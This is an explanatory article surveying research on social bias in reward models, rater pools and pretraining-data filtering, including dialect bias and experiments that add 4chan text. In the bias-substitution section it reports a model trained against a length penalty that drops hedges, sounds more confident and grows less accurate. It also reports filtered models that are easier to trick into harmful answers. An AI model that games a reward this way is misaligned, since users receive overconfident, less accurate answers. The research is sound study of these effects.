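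The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the headings "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups" and "Uphold fairness", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness is not named among them. The closest value is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the new structure probably doesn't reflect a new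 policy on protected groups.

Rules like these settle the easy cases. A rater can use a ban on hateful content to reject an insult, but not to decide whether half of the chefs a model invents should be women, or whether a slightly less friendly answer to someone who writes in dialect is unfair. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the new version in general, saying that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

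The rules also reflect the company's interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals. That gives the company a stronger reason to prevent a shocking sentence, which a user can screenshot and share, than to prevent a small difference that appears only across thousands of answers.

### Beliefs, identity and offence

Raters with the same instructions can still disagree about what is offensive, and their judgments tend to vary with their politics and attitudes to race. In the best-known study of this, Sap and colleagues (2022) asked 641 people about both and had them rate a small set of social media posts. Participants who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English (AAE) as toxic.

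In feedback training, a rater with such beliefs would let some racist answers pass and mark down harmless ones written in a Black dialect. The study measured toxicity ratings rather than comparisons of a chatbot's answers, but both tasks require the same kind of judgement.

In 2023 Santy and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries, collecting judgements from 1,096 people in 87 countries and comparing them with existing datasets and models. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the datasets and models agreed most with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. This fits poorly with Lambert's rule of thumb that human comparisons are noisy but have little systematic bias. Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but not a leaning that most raters share.

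Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a rater's temporary state can have the same effect as a lasting belief. They hypothesize that people who label distressing material for long periods start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If strain affects 20% of comparisons and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model this is a reward gap of only 0.12, but with β at 0.1 it would raise the comforting answer's share from 50% to 77%.

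Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift. It would also add less information than hiring the same number of independent raters. If raters work in teams of 200 and their judgements within a team have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

These values are illustrative, and the paper contains no data from raters. Most of the evidence that such work causes strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. A planned pilot would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable by giving 200 prompts to three successive versions of one open model, Tülu 3 8B. Even a positive result could not show that the raters' state caused the models' emotional style.

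One of the paper's arguments applies directly to prejudice. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons. If these come from the same pool of raters as the training data, the test will count the model as accurate when it reproduces a prejudice the raters share.

### A neutral average that hides two biases

A reward model learns from raters' choices, but it may also keep stereotypes from human text, because developers usually build it by training a pretrained language model to output a score. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models that can score answers. These included 16 dedicated reward models and others trained with DPO, whose scores they calculated from the change in each answer's probability.

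Ghazaryan and Dönmez's main test used StereoSet, a benchmark in which each item has a short context and several possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it, and one unrelated to the context. They recorded which continuation scored higher and reported the log odds, where 0 means an even split and a positive number means the counter-stereotype usually scored higher.

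The overall figure for Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded reward model, was −0.037, which looks almost neutral. Converting the published log odds back into counts shows how that figure arose.

| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Counter-stereotype scored higher | Share | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 88 | 36% | −0.560 |
| Profession | 827 | 349 | 42% | −0.315 |
| Race | 976 | 558 | 57% | +0.289 |
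| Religion | 78 | 47 | 60% | +0.416 |
| All | 2,123 | 1,042 | 49% | −0.037 |

The reward model leaned towards stereotypes about gender and professions and away from those about race and religion, and these tendencies cancelled out overall. But reinforcement learning responds to the scores for each request, so training with this reward model could make a language model's descriptions of women more stereotyped and its descriptions of Black people less so. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train a language model with these scores, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

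The other four models studied closely were all highly rated, and all favoured gender stereotypes to some degree. The result for religion is less certain, because 78 pairs are too few to rule out chance for four of the five models. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, while none clearly favoured the counter-stereotype in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the counter-stereotype.

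This complicates the explanation offered by Ganguli and colleagues, who found relatively little remaining bias on race and gender and suspected that raters had concentrated on those topics. Raters' attention could explain the progress on race, but then gender should have improved too. Perhaps raters notice racial stereotypes more easily, while a caring mother or a practical father seems like ordinary description to them, but nobody has tested this.

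### What benchmark rank reveals

Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety. Across the 24 models with published results, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that RewardBench scores correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious ones (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which suggests that higher-ranked models show more gender stereotyping.

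The negative correlation is weak evidence because it could be due to chance (p = 0.07) and mostly reflects a difference between two types of model. Models trained with DPO scored close to neutral on gender, whereas dedicated reward models favoured the stereotype whatever their rank. Among dedicated reward models alone, the correlation was 0.18, also not significantly different from 0.

The positive correlation for race vanished when the researchers compared only models built on the same family of base models, such as Llama 3, so the choice of base model predicted racial stereotypes better than the benchmark score did. This is some evidence that a reward model's prejudices come partly from its pretraining, in which case changing the raters would not be enough to remove them.

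Results for the same bias also varied with the test and the wording of the prompt. ArmoRM-8B showed no clear preference for men or women on pairs of Winogender sentences that differed only in a pronoun, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. Skywork-8B gave the male version the higher score in about 73% of Winogender pairs, but in only about 61% when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion. A developer who ran only one test with one wording could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

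Avoiding stereotypes sometimes meant preferring irrelevant text. Four of the five models scored a stereotyped continuation above an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs, which is reasonable if the alternative makes no sense. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, scored the irrelevant text higher in 56% of pairs. Among the 16 dedicated reward models, those with stronger avoidance generally had a weaker preference for the relevant continuation. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B no longer preferred irrelevant text, but it also no longer avoided stereotypes overall.

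### Reward models and dialect

Reward models might also have covert bias. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench examples. They used fixed rules of grammar and pronunciation to translate each request and both answers into AAE, then checked how often each model still scored the preferred answer higher.

Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by about 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant in 12. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model favoured a refusal when the request and answers were in mainstream English, but in the AAE version it favoured an answer that gave out a number. If such errors carry over into training, AAE speakers could get less helpful and less safe answers, even if no answer expressed a negative opinion of them.

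The researchers then compared scores for the same text in the two dialects. On the machine translations, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) between 0.44 and 1.03. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. Most of these pairs were the tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used for matched guise probing.

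AAE speakers said the pronunciation rules preserved meaning well but rated the resulting text only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have scored it lower for being awkward rather than for being in AAE. The human-written test also had a weakness, because it gave the models a tweet with no request to answer. The evidence that the models are less accurate on translated AAE is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that they generally score the dialect lower is mixed.

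Mire and colleagues also found that the reward models favoured replies in mainstream English when the request was in AAE. It is less clear whether this is a fault. Some AAE speakers might want an assistant to answer in their dialect, while others might find it presumptuous or mocking. The researchers say developers should work with AAE speakers to find out, and a few general-purpose raters cannot replace that work.

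The same problem could affect many other groups. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, audited reward models across nine characteristics, including age, gender and ethnicity. They found significant differences between groups, both in how well the models predicted people's choices and in how highly they scored answers associated with each group. These differences need separate tests, because if women and men share a prejudice against women, a reward model could predict both sexes' choices equally well and still score answers about women lower.

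### Does preference training amplify existing bias?

Ovalle and colleagues studied bias towards transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people, whom most bias benchmarks leave out. They had models continue openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", then used a classifier to label each continuation as positive, negative or neutral towards the person. The 90,000 prompts combined 100 names with 50 gender identities and 18 ways of disclosing them.

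They tested four base models and three further versions of each. The table shows how many percentage points more often the continuations were negative for gender-diverse people than for people with a binary gender identity.

| Model | Base | Imitation only | DPO only | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
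| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The researchers used preference data intended to make the models helpful and harmless. When they applied DPO directly to the base models, the gap narrowed in both Pythia models, barely changed in Llama 7B, and more than doubled in Llama 13B. When they did imitation training first, as developers normally do, the gap widened in three of the four models.

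More than nine-tenths of the increase in Llama 13B, and about half of it in Llama 7B, had already appeared after imitation training, before preference training began. As in Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3, the example answers that people wrote or selected mattered at least as much as the raters' choices.

A classifier labels both a slur and a story about discrimination as negative. Before DPO, Llama 13B continued one opening with a bigender person's slow but important transition. Afterwards, it described a person who was living a lie and feared that her bosses would fire her. Ovalle and colleagues found harmful stereotypes in the trained models' output, including portrayals of gender-diverse people as mentally unstable, but they also describe a broader shift towards tragic stories. Raters may have taken these stories for sympathy, but someone who has just come out and reads only about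 hardship is still getting a stereotype.

### When one correction produces another bias

A developer who discovers a bias in a reward model can add a penalty for it, but the main model may then learn another way to get a high score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto a related feature without improving the answers.

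In their main experiment, they trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty was the cause.

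A model trained to be brief probably leaves out phrases like "I'm not certain, but" because they add length and because reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the correction a success.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is a general problem with fixed test sets. A real improvement, a substitution and an overshoot can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. This happens because training moves the model towards answers the set may hardly contain. To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to examine what the model writes after training with the corrected reward, and measure features besides the one they targeted. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found none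 with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution.

Correcting a bias in a reward model can also create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on short and long versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, along with wrong answers. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal numbers reduced both biases. The technique worked poorly on the tendency to agree with users, and Fein and colleagues expect fairness to be similarly hard to correct.

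None of these experiments involved a protected group, so substitution between social biases remains a prediction. For example, if a developer penalised words such as "caring" in descriptions of women, a model could avoid the penalty but keep the stereotype by writing about family duties. It could also avoid the penalty by describing women vaguely. Skywork-8B's opposite leanings on race and gender are not evidence of substitution, because nobody measured its gender bias before and after a correction for race.

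### Changing whose judgement counts

The most direct remedy is to recruit more varied raters. This would help where members of a group recognise something others miss, as AAE speakers presumably would with dialect. But if training still averages everyone's choices, a small group's objections may have little effect, as in the earlier worked example. The minority's choices therefore need more weight, and somebody has to decide how much. Demographic quotas are also an imperfect guide to judgement, because Sap and colleagues found that raters' judgements were linked to their beliefs, which people of the same race or sex do not all share.

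Developers could publish how raters split on each comparison instead of only the winner. Researchers could then see whether the minority in a 55–45 split includes a group with a consistent objection. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues introduced a related proposal called jury learning. A model predicts how individual raters would judge a text, and the developer chooses a jury with a stated composition. In their evaluation, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the decisions. Jury learning makes the choice of judges visible, but it does not show which jury is right. Detailed records about raters also put their privacy at risk. In a group of 40 contractors, a nationality, an age bracket and a gender could identify someone.

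Members of the public can also give feedback on the written rules for a model, rather than on individual answers. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI ran a pilot study in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback connected with the February 2025 version. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further in 2023, when they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. The model Anthropic trained on the resulting principles had lower bias scores on BBQ in all nine categories than a comparable model trained on Anthropic's own principles. The Sparrow results showed that part of such an improvement can come from abstaining more often.

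The main objection to public input is that a majority can vote for its own prejudices or overlook a problem that affects few people. Most people would probably agree that an assistant should treat everyone fairly, but that principle does not settle whether fairness means equal treatment or equal outcomes. The company also still decides whom to ask, which proposals to adopt and how to turn them into training data.

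AI raters can apply written rules to millions of answers without tiring, and they can quickly relabel all the data when a developer changes a rule. They could also compare answers to the same question in two dialects, which human raters rarely get to do. But an AI rater has also been through pretraining and post-training, and may apply a fair rule with prejudices it acquired there. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to Tülu 3, for which GPT-4o wrote some of the example answers and also judged comparisons. Any bias in GPT-4o's judgements could have passed into the new model without another human rater being involved.

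Using a single AI rater removes the variety that a human workforce provides. Some errors cancel out among 1,000 people with different prejudices, but if one model makes the same error in every comparison, collecting more labels only reinforces that error in the reward model. Developers could combine several AI raters, but these may share an error if they were trained on similar text or on each other's answers. Developers would still need people to check the results, including people from the groups whose treatment is at issue.

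## Removing harmful text before training

Human or AI raters correct a model after it has learned from prejudiced text. Developers can also try to remove that text before pretraining, so that there is less to correct. Most leading developers do some filtering. It works well on certain content, but prejudice is hard to filter out because models learn much of it from sentences that nobody would call harmful.

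### Why meaning and prejudice come together

A model learns what a word means largely from the words around it. "Nurse" and "doctor" both often appear near "patient" and "ward", which is enough to show that they are related. Before large language models, researchers stored such patterns as word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar contexts close together. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measured human biases in these embeddings. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes their conclusion that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes a similar result from 2016, in which embeddings related "man" to "computer programmer" as they related "woman" to "homemaker".

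The link between "nurse" and "she" comes from the same statistics. Suppose women hold 87 of every 100 nursing jobs, but writers use "she" for 95 of every 100 nurses they mention. The 87 reflects who does the job, and the other eight may reflect who writers expect to do it. These influences aren't fully separate, because expectations also affect who becomes a nurse. The text also doesn't show which writers were describing a real woman and which were assuming the nurse was a woman.

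"The nurse said she would be back at six" is harmless and may well be true. The stereotype exists only in the proportions across many thousands of such sentences, so a filter that judges one document at a time finds nothing to remove. Sparrow's raters had the same difficulty with bias that showed up only across many answers. Deleting every sentence that links "nurse" with "she" would remove the stereotype, but also most of the text's information about real nurses.

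*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured a more troubling association in C4, a large collection of web pages Google built to train its T5 model. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model built on T5 showed the same bias when it had to guess, for example, which of two women was a bad driver. Some of the negative words near "Arab" may come from accurate reports of wars rather than from hostile writers, and counting words can't distinguish the two.

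The 7.5 percentage point gap shrank to 4.5 points in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. Choosing sources carefully might therefore weaken a particular association. Dodge and colleagues doubt that this would work for many biases at once, and they did not retrain a model to test the idea.

### How pretraining filters work

The simplest pretraining filter is a list of forbidden words. The C4 dataset excluded any page that contained even one word on its list. The list came from a search engine, which used it to keep offensive words out of autocomplete suggestions. It included "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

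Suppose such a filter deletes three documents because they all contain the same slur against Black people. The first is a forum post in which someone uses the slur to abuse a neighbour. The second is a history book that quotes it from a leaflet against school integration. The third is a social media post in which a Black writer uses it affectionately to greet a friend.

Only the first deletion does what the developer wanted. Deleting the history book removes an explanation of who used the word and what harm it did, and deleting the greeting removes some of the everyday language of the people the filter was supposed to protect. A polite argument that Black people make bad employees stays in the training data because it contains no listed word. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists on web text for these reasons.

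A classifier, which is a model trained on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, can take context into account. It estimates the probability that a new document is harmful, and the developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A good classifier would probably keep the history book, but whether it keeps the greeting depends on who labelled the examples. If they tended to mark posts in African American English (AAE) as toxic, as some participants did in the 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, the classifier will mark similar text as toxic across millions of pages.

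A newer approach estimates what each piece of text does to the model. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used influence functions, a statistical method for predicting how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence(t) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(t)

t is a token in the training text, and L(t) is the model's error in predicting it. ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each of the model's internal numbers. The matrix H describes how the total error curves as those numbers change. The product −H⁻¹ · ∇L(t) estimates how the numbers would shift if t counted slightly more in training. The function f is the average log probability of a set of toxic sentence endings minus that of a set of harmless ones, so ∇f converts the shift into a change in toxicity. Without subtracting the harmless endings, punctuation and words like "the" would get high scores.

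Deleting the documents with the highest influence did not work well. In an early test with a simpler version of the score, removing 10% of the training text reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of it reduced toxicity by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. IF-GUIDE therefore keeps the text but penalizes about 2% of the tokens by reversing their training signal, so that the model learns to make them less likely.

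The table compares the methods on Pythia-1B, a small open model. The toxicity columns show the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. "Implied" toxicity includes stereotypes and veiled insults. The last column shows results on a test of general ability in which the model must supply the final word of a story passage.

| Method | Toxic | Implied toxicity | Correct final word |
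|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.1% | 56.3% | 50.9% |
| Word-list filter | 44.8% | 45.5% | 49.8% |
| Classifier filter | 35.7% | 41.0% | 49.1% |
| DPO after pretraining | 43.3% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| IF-GUIDE | 6.5% | 23.0% | 46.4% |

Both filters reduced toxicity without much loss of ability, and the classifier worked about as well as DPO or better. IF-GUIDE was far more effective but lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points. The same toxicity classifier selected IF-GUIDE's examples and scored the results in the "Toxic" column, which may exaggerate the method's benefit. The improvement was smaller for implied toxicity, which a different classifier scored. The models also trained on only a billion tokens, thousands of times less than current commercial models use.

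### What filters remove by mistake

The best-known evidence on the side effects of filtering is from 2021 and covers filters and models that are now old. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 pages excluded by C4's word list into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to exclude pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage.

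The list also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 12 open collections of training text. Their counts for C4 imply that the word list removed 37% of AAE documents, close to the earlier figure. But AAE made up only 0.11% of documents before the list was applied, so the dialect would have been rare without the list too. Across the collections, the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%, and it was lower still in a collection limited to educational text. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than filtering, since everyday speech rarely appears in writing online.

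They also tested 16 newer filters, which use models to judge language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English, but the dialect labels are too unreliable for this to be clear confirmation of bias. When AAE speakers read a sample of the C4 texts that the dialect classifier had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many texts labeled AAE were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a good filter should probably remove. The same problem affects the 42% figure from 2021, because both studies used the same dialect classifier.

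Filtering can also leave a distorted picture of a dialect. The speakers judged that 51% of the texts with AAE features in filtered C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies that imitated the dialect in advertising. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) links this scarcity of good examples to models' poor handling of AAE, but its experiment varied users' prompts, not the training text. A direct test would compare how well two models serve AAE speakers, one trained with the filter and one without.

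The closest evidence on service comes from Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied several techniques for reducing toxicity and found that the models then wrote worse text when the prompt was in AAE or mentioned a minority group. Some of these techniques steer a finished model as it writes, so this is not direct evidence about pretraining filters, but the same cause could easily affect filters. In datasets used to detect toxicity, names of minority groups and features of AAE often appear in the comments labelled toxic, and the techniques treated them as signs of toxicity in themselves.

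Longpre and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering may also require developers to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that is better at identifying it. Further training reduced the effects of such pretraining choices but did not eliminate them.

Research from 2025 supports the same conclusion. Two teams trained models on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content, then gave them safety training. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), both teams found that these models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models pretrained on unfiltered text. The teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, which would be a reason to keep some toxic text in the training data.

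Current filters are more elaborate than C4's. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters. The company recorded dozens of measurements for each of 97 billion web documents, including a count of blocked words. It removed personal data and sexual and other "not safe for work" content, but its quality filters removed far more text, cutting the deduplicated English web text from 47 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion (86%). If such filters classify dialect as poor writing, they could do much more damage than a list of slurs.

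Reflection AI found a similar problem with technical writing. Standard quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the web text on science, code and mathematics that the company kept, so it wrote separate rules for those subjects. Developers could also measure how much useful text in dialects their rules would remove.

### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Filtering has worked best on dangerous scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Their filter had two stages:

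1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
2. A classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether each one contained the unwanted knowledge or just ordinary biology.

The strictest filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms. Models trained on the filtered text did no better than chance on a test of the unwanted knowledge that didn't let them compare the possible answers. Their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

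The researchers also tested whether someone could undo the protection by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. However, they could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

These results seem to conflict with findings on filtering toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had filtered for harmful content and found them no more consistently resistant to retraining than unfiltered ones. A few examples in the prompt could also bring the harmful behaviour back.

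They propose that the difference lies in what the filter removes. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct it. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge. A model that has learned ordinary words for dirt, animals and stupidity has what it needs to write an insult, even if it has seen very few insults.

The evidence for this explanation is stronger for knowledge than for tendencies. The result about knowledge comes from a controlled experiment, although it covers only one subject and one size of model. O'Brien and colleagues present the claim about tendencies as speculation. The models filtered for harmful content were smaller than those in the knowledge experiment, and a different team trained them on different data. Neither team removed both a subject and a tendency from the same text with the same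 method and compared how easily each came back.

The conjecture is also narrower than it first appears. Filtering did make toxic continuations less common in the IF-GUIDE comparison, but the change seems to hold up poorly when someone tries to reverse it. A lower rate of insults is still an improvement for users who aren't trying to provoke the model.

### Hiding words instead of deleting documents

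In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) developed a more precise filter that works on individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, those tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

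Replacing the tokens was the most effective method. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. The model trained with replaced tokens scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology, and no worse in more distant subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

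Rathi and Radford then tested whether a model could learn to refuse questions about a subject it knew almost nothing about. They trained their models to decline health questions but answer everything else. The model with the placeholders declined health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered the others. The model trained without the medical documents declined ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

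This looks like the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues found with toxicity, where filtering made the unwanted content harder to recognise. Rathi and Radford argue that the two tasks differ. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, because filtering has left the medical vocabulary unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text. A model trained on text filtered for toxicity has seen these words, though not as insults, so it can't recognise toxic text by its unfamiliar vocabulary.

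Rathi and Radford tested part of this explanation by checking whether the filtered models' internal numbers distinguished one kind of text from another. The models could separate medical from other text almost as well as unfiltered models, but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. This fits the idea that they recognise medicine as unfamiliar without understanding it. But the researchers did not filter any toxic text, so their account of toxicity is still a hypothesis.

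Neither group of researchers tested prejudice, which probably includes both knowledge and tendencies. A conspiracy theory about Jewish bankers has its own names, dates and supposed events, so a filter might remove it much as it would remove a branch of medicine. A token-level filter could hide the slur in the history book and keep the historian's explanation. But it could do little about the sentence in which the nurse said she would be back at six, because the model needs every word in it for other purposes.

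## Keeping harmful text and teaching the model about it

Developers filter harmful text because they assume a model is better off without it. Some researchers argue that they should keep part of it, because a model that has read very few insults may be harder to train out of insulting people. Their argument has four steps:

1. To avoid a kind of behaviour reliably, a model has to recognise it, and it learns to do so from examples.
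2. Filtering can't remove every trace of a general tendency such as toxicity, and post-training mostly suppresses what remains without erasing it. Developers will therefore have to control the behaviour whatever they filter.
3. Control works best if the model represents the behaviour separately from everything else. If toxicity is tangled up with slang, for example, suppressing one also damages the other.
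4. More examples of the behaviour give the model a more separate representation of it.

If all this is true, a developer should accept a more toxic base model in exchange for a less toxic assistant. Longpre and colleagues found that filtered models are worse at identifying toxic text, which supports the first step of the argument. The idea that extra toxic text makes correction easier is more surprising, and researchers have tested it directly.

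### Mixing 4chan into the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models with the design of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They trained every model on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, a dataset of filtered web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive and extreme content. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mixture.

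They measured toxicity by having the models continue 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted ordinary web text, because a correction is of little use if it ruins the model's writing.

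They then tried several corrections. One was a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text. Another was steering, which adjusts some of the model's internal numbers while it writes to make its output less toxic. They also tried imitation training and DPO, both with general-purpose data. The table compares the model trained only on C4 ("clean") with the one trained on 10% 4chan text.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, clean | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
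|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Imitation training | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

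Without correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model with the same correction. The difference was small after imitation training, but DPO hardly changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts and cut the other model's from 46.1 to 13.0.

Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest toxicity scores, but it also raised the model's prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. It is fairer to compare corrections that harmed the models' predictions by similar amounts. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model both gave an error of just under 2.9. The 4chan model was then far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts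 (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the 4chan model matched or beat the clean model with medium steering on both tests, and its predictions were harmed less.

Adding more toxic text didn't always help. Steering worked best at 10% and DPO at 10% to 15%, and both worked less well at 20%. Li and colleagues deliberately made the 25% mixture excessive, and they advise developers to find the right share by experiment. They also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, but with so few prompts that difference could be due to chance.

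### Why toxicity might become easier to remove

The reweighting formula doesn't predict this result. If DPO multiplied the odds of a toxic answer by the same factor in both models, the model that started out more toxic would end up more toxic. DPO must therefore have had a stronger effect on the model trained on 4chan data. That model may have represented more clearly what the rejected answers had in common, so the correction generalized better to new prompts.

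Li and colleagues explain this in terms of directions. A model seems to store many concepts as directions in the space of its internal numbers, so that moving along one of them makes the text more toxic, or more formal. It has more concepts than numbers to store them in, so the directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

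Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept i. The product is 0 if two directions are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they lie on the same line. If two concepts have an entanglement of 0.8, moving the model one step along one concept's direction also moves it 0.8 of a step along the other's.

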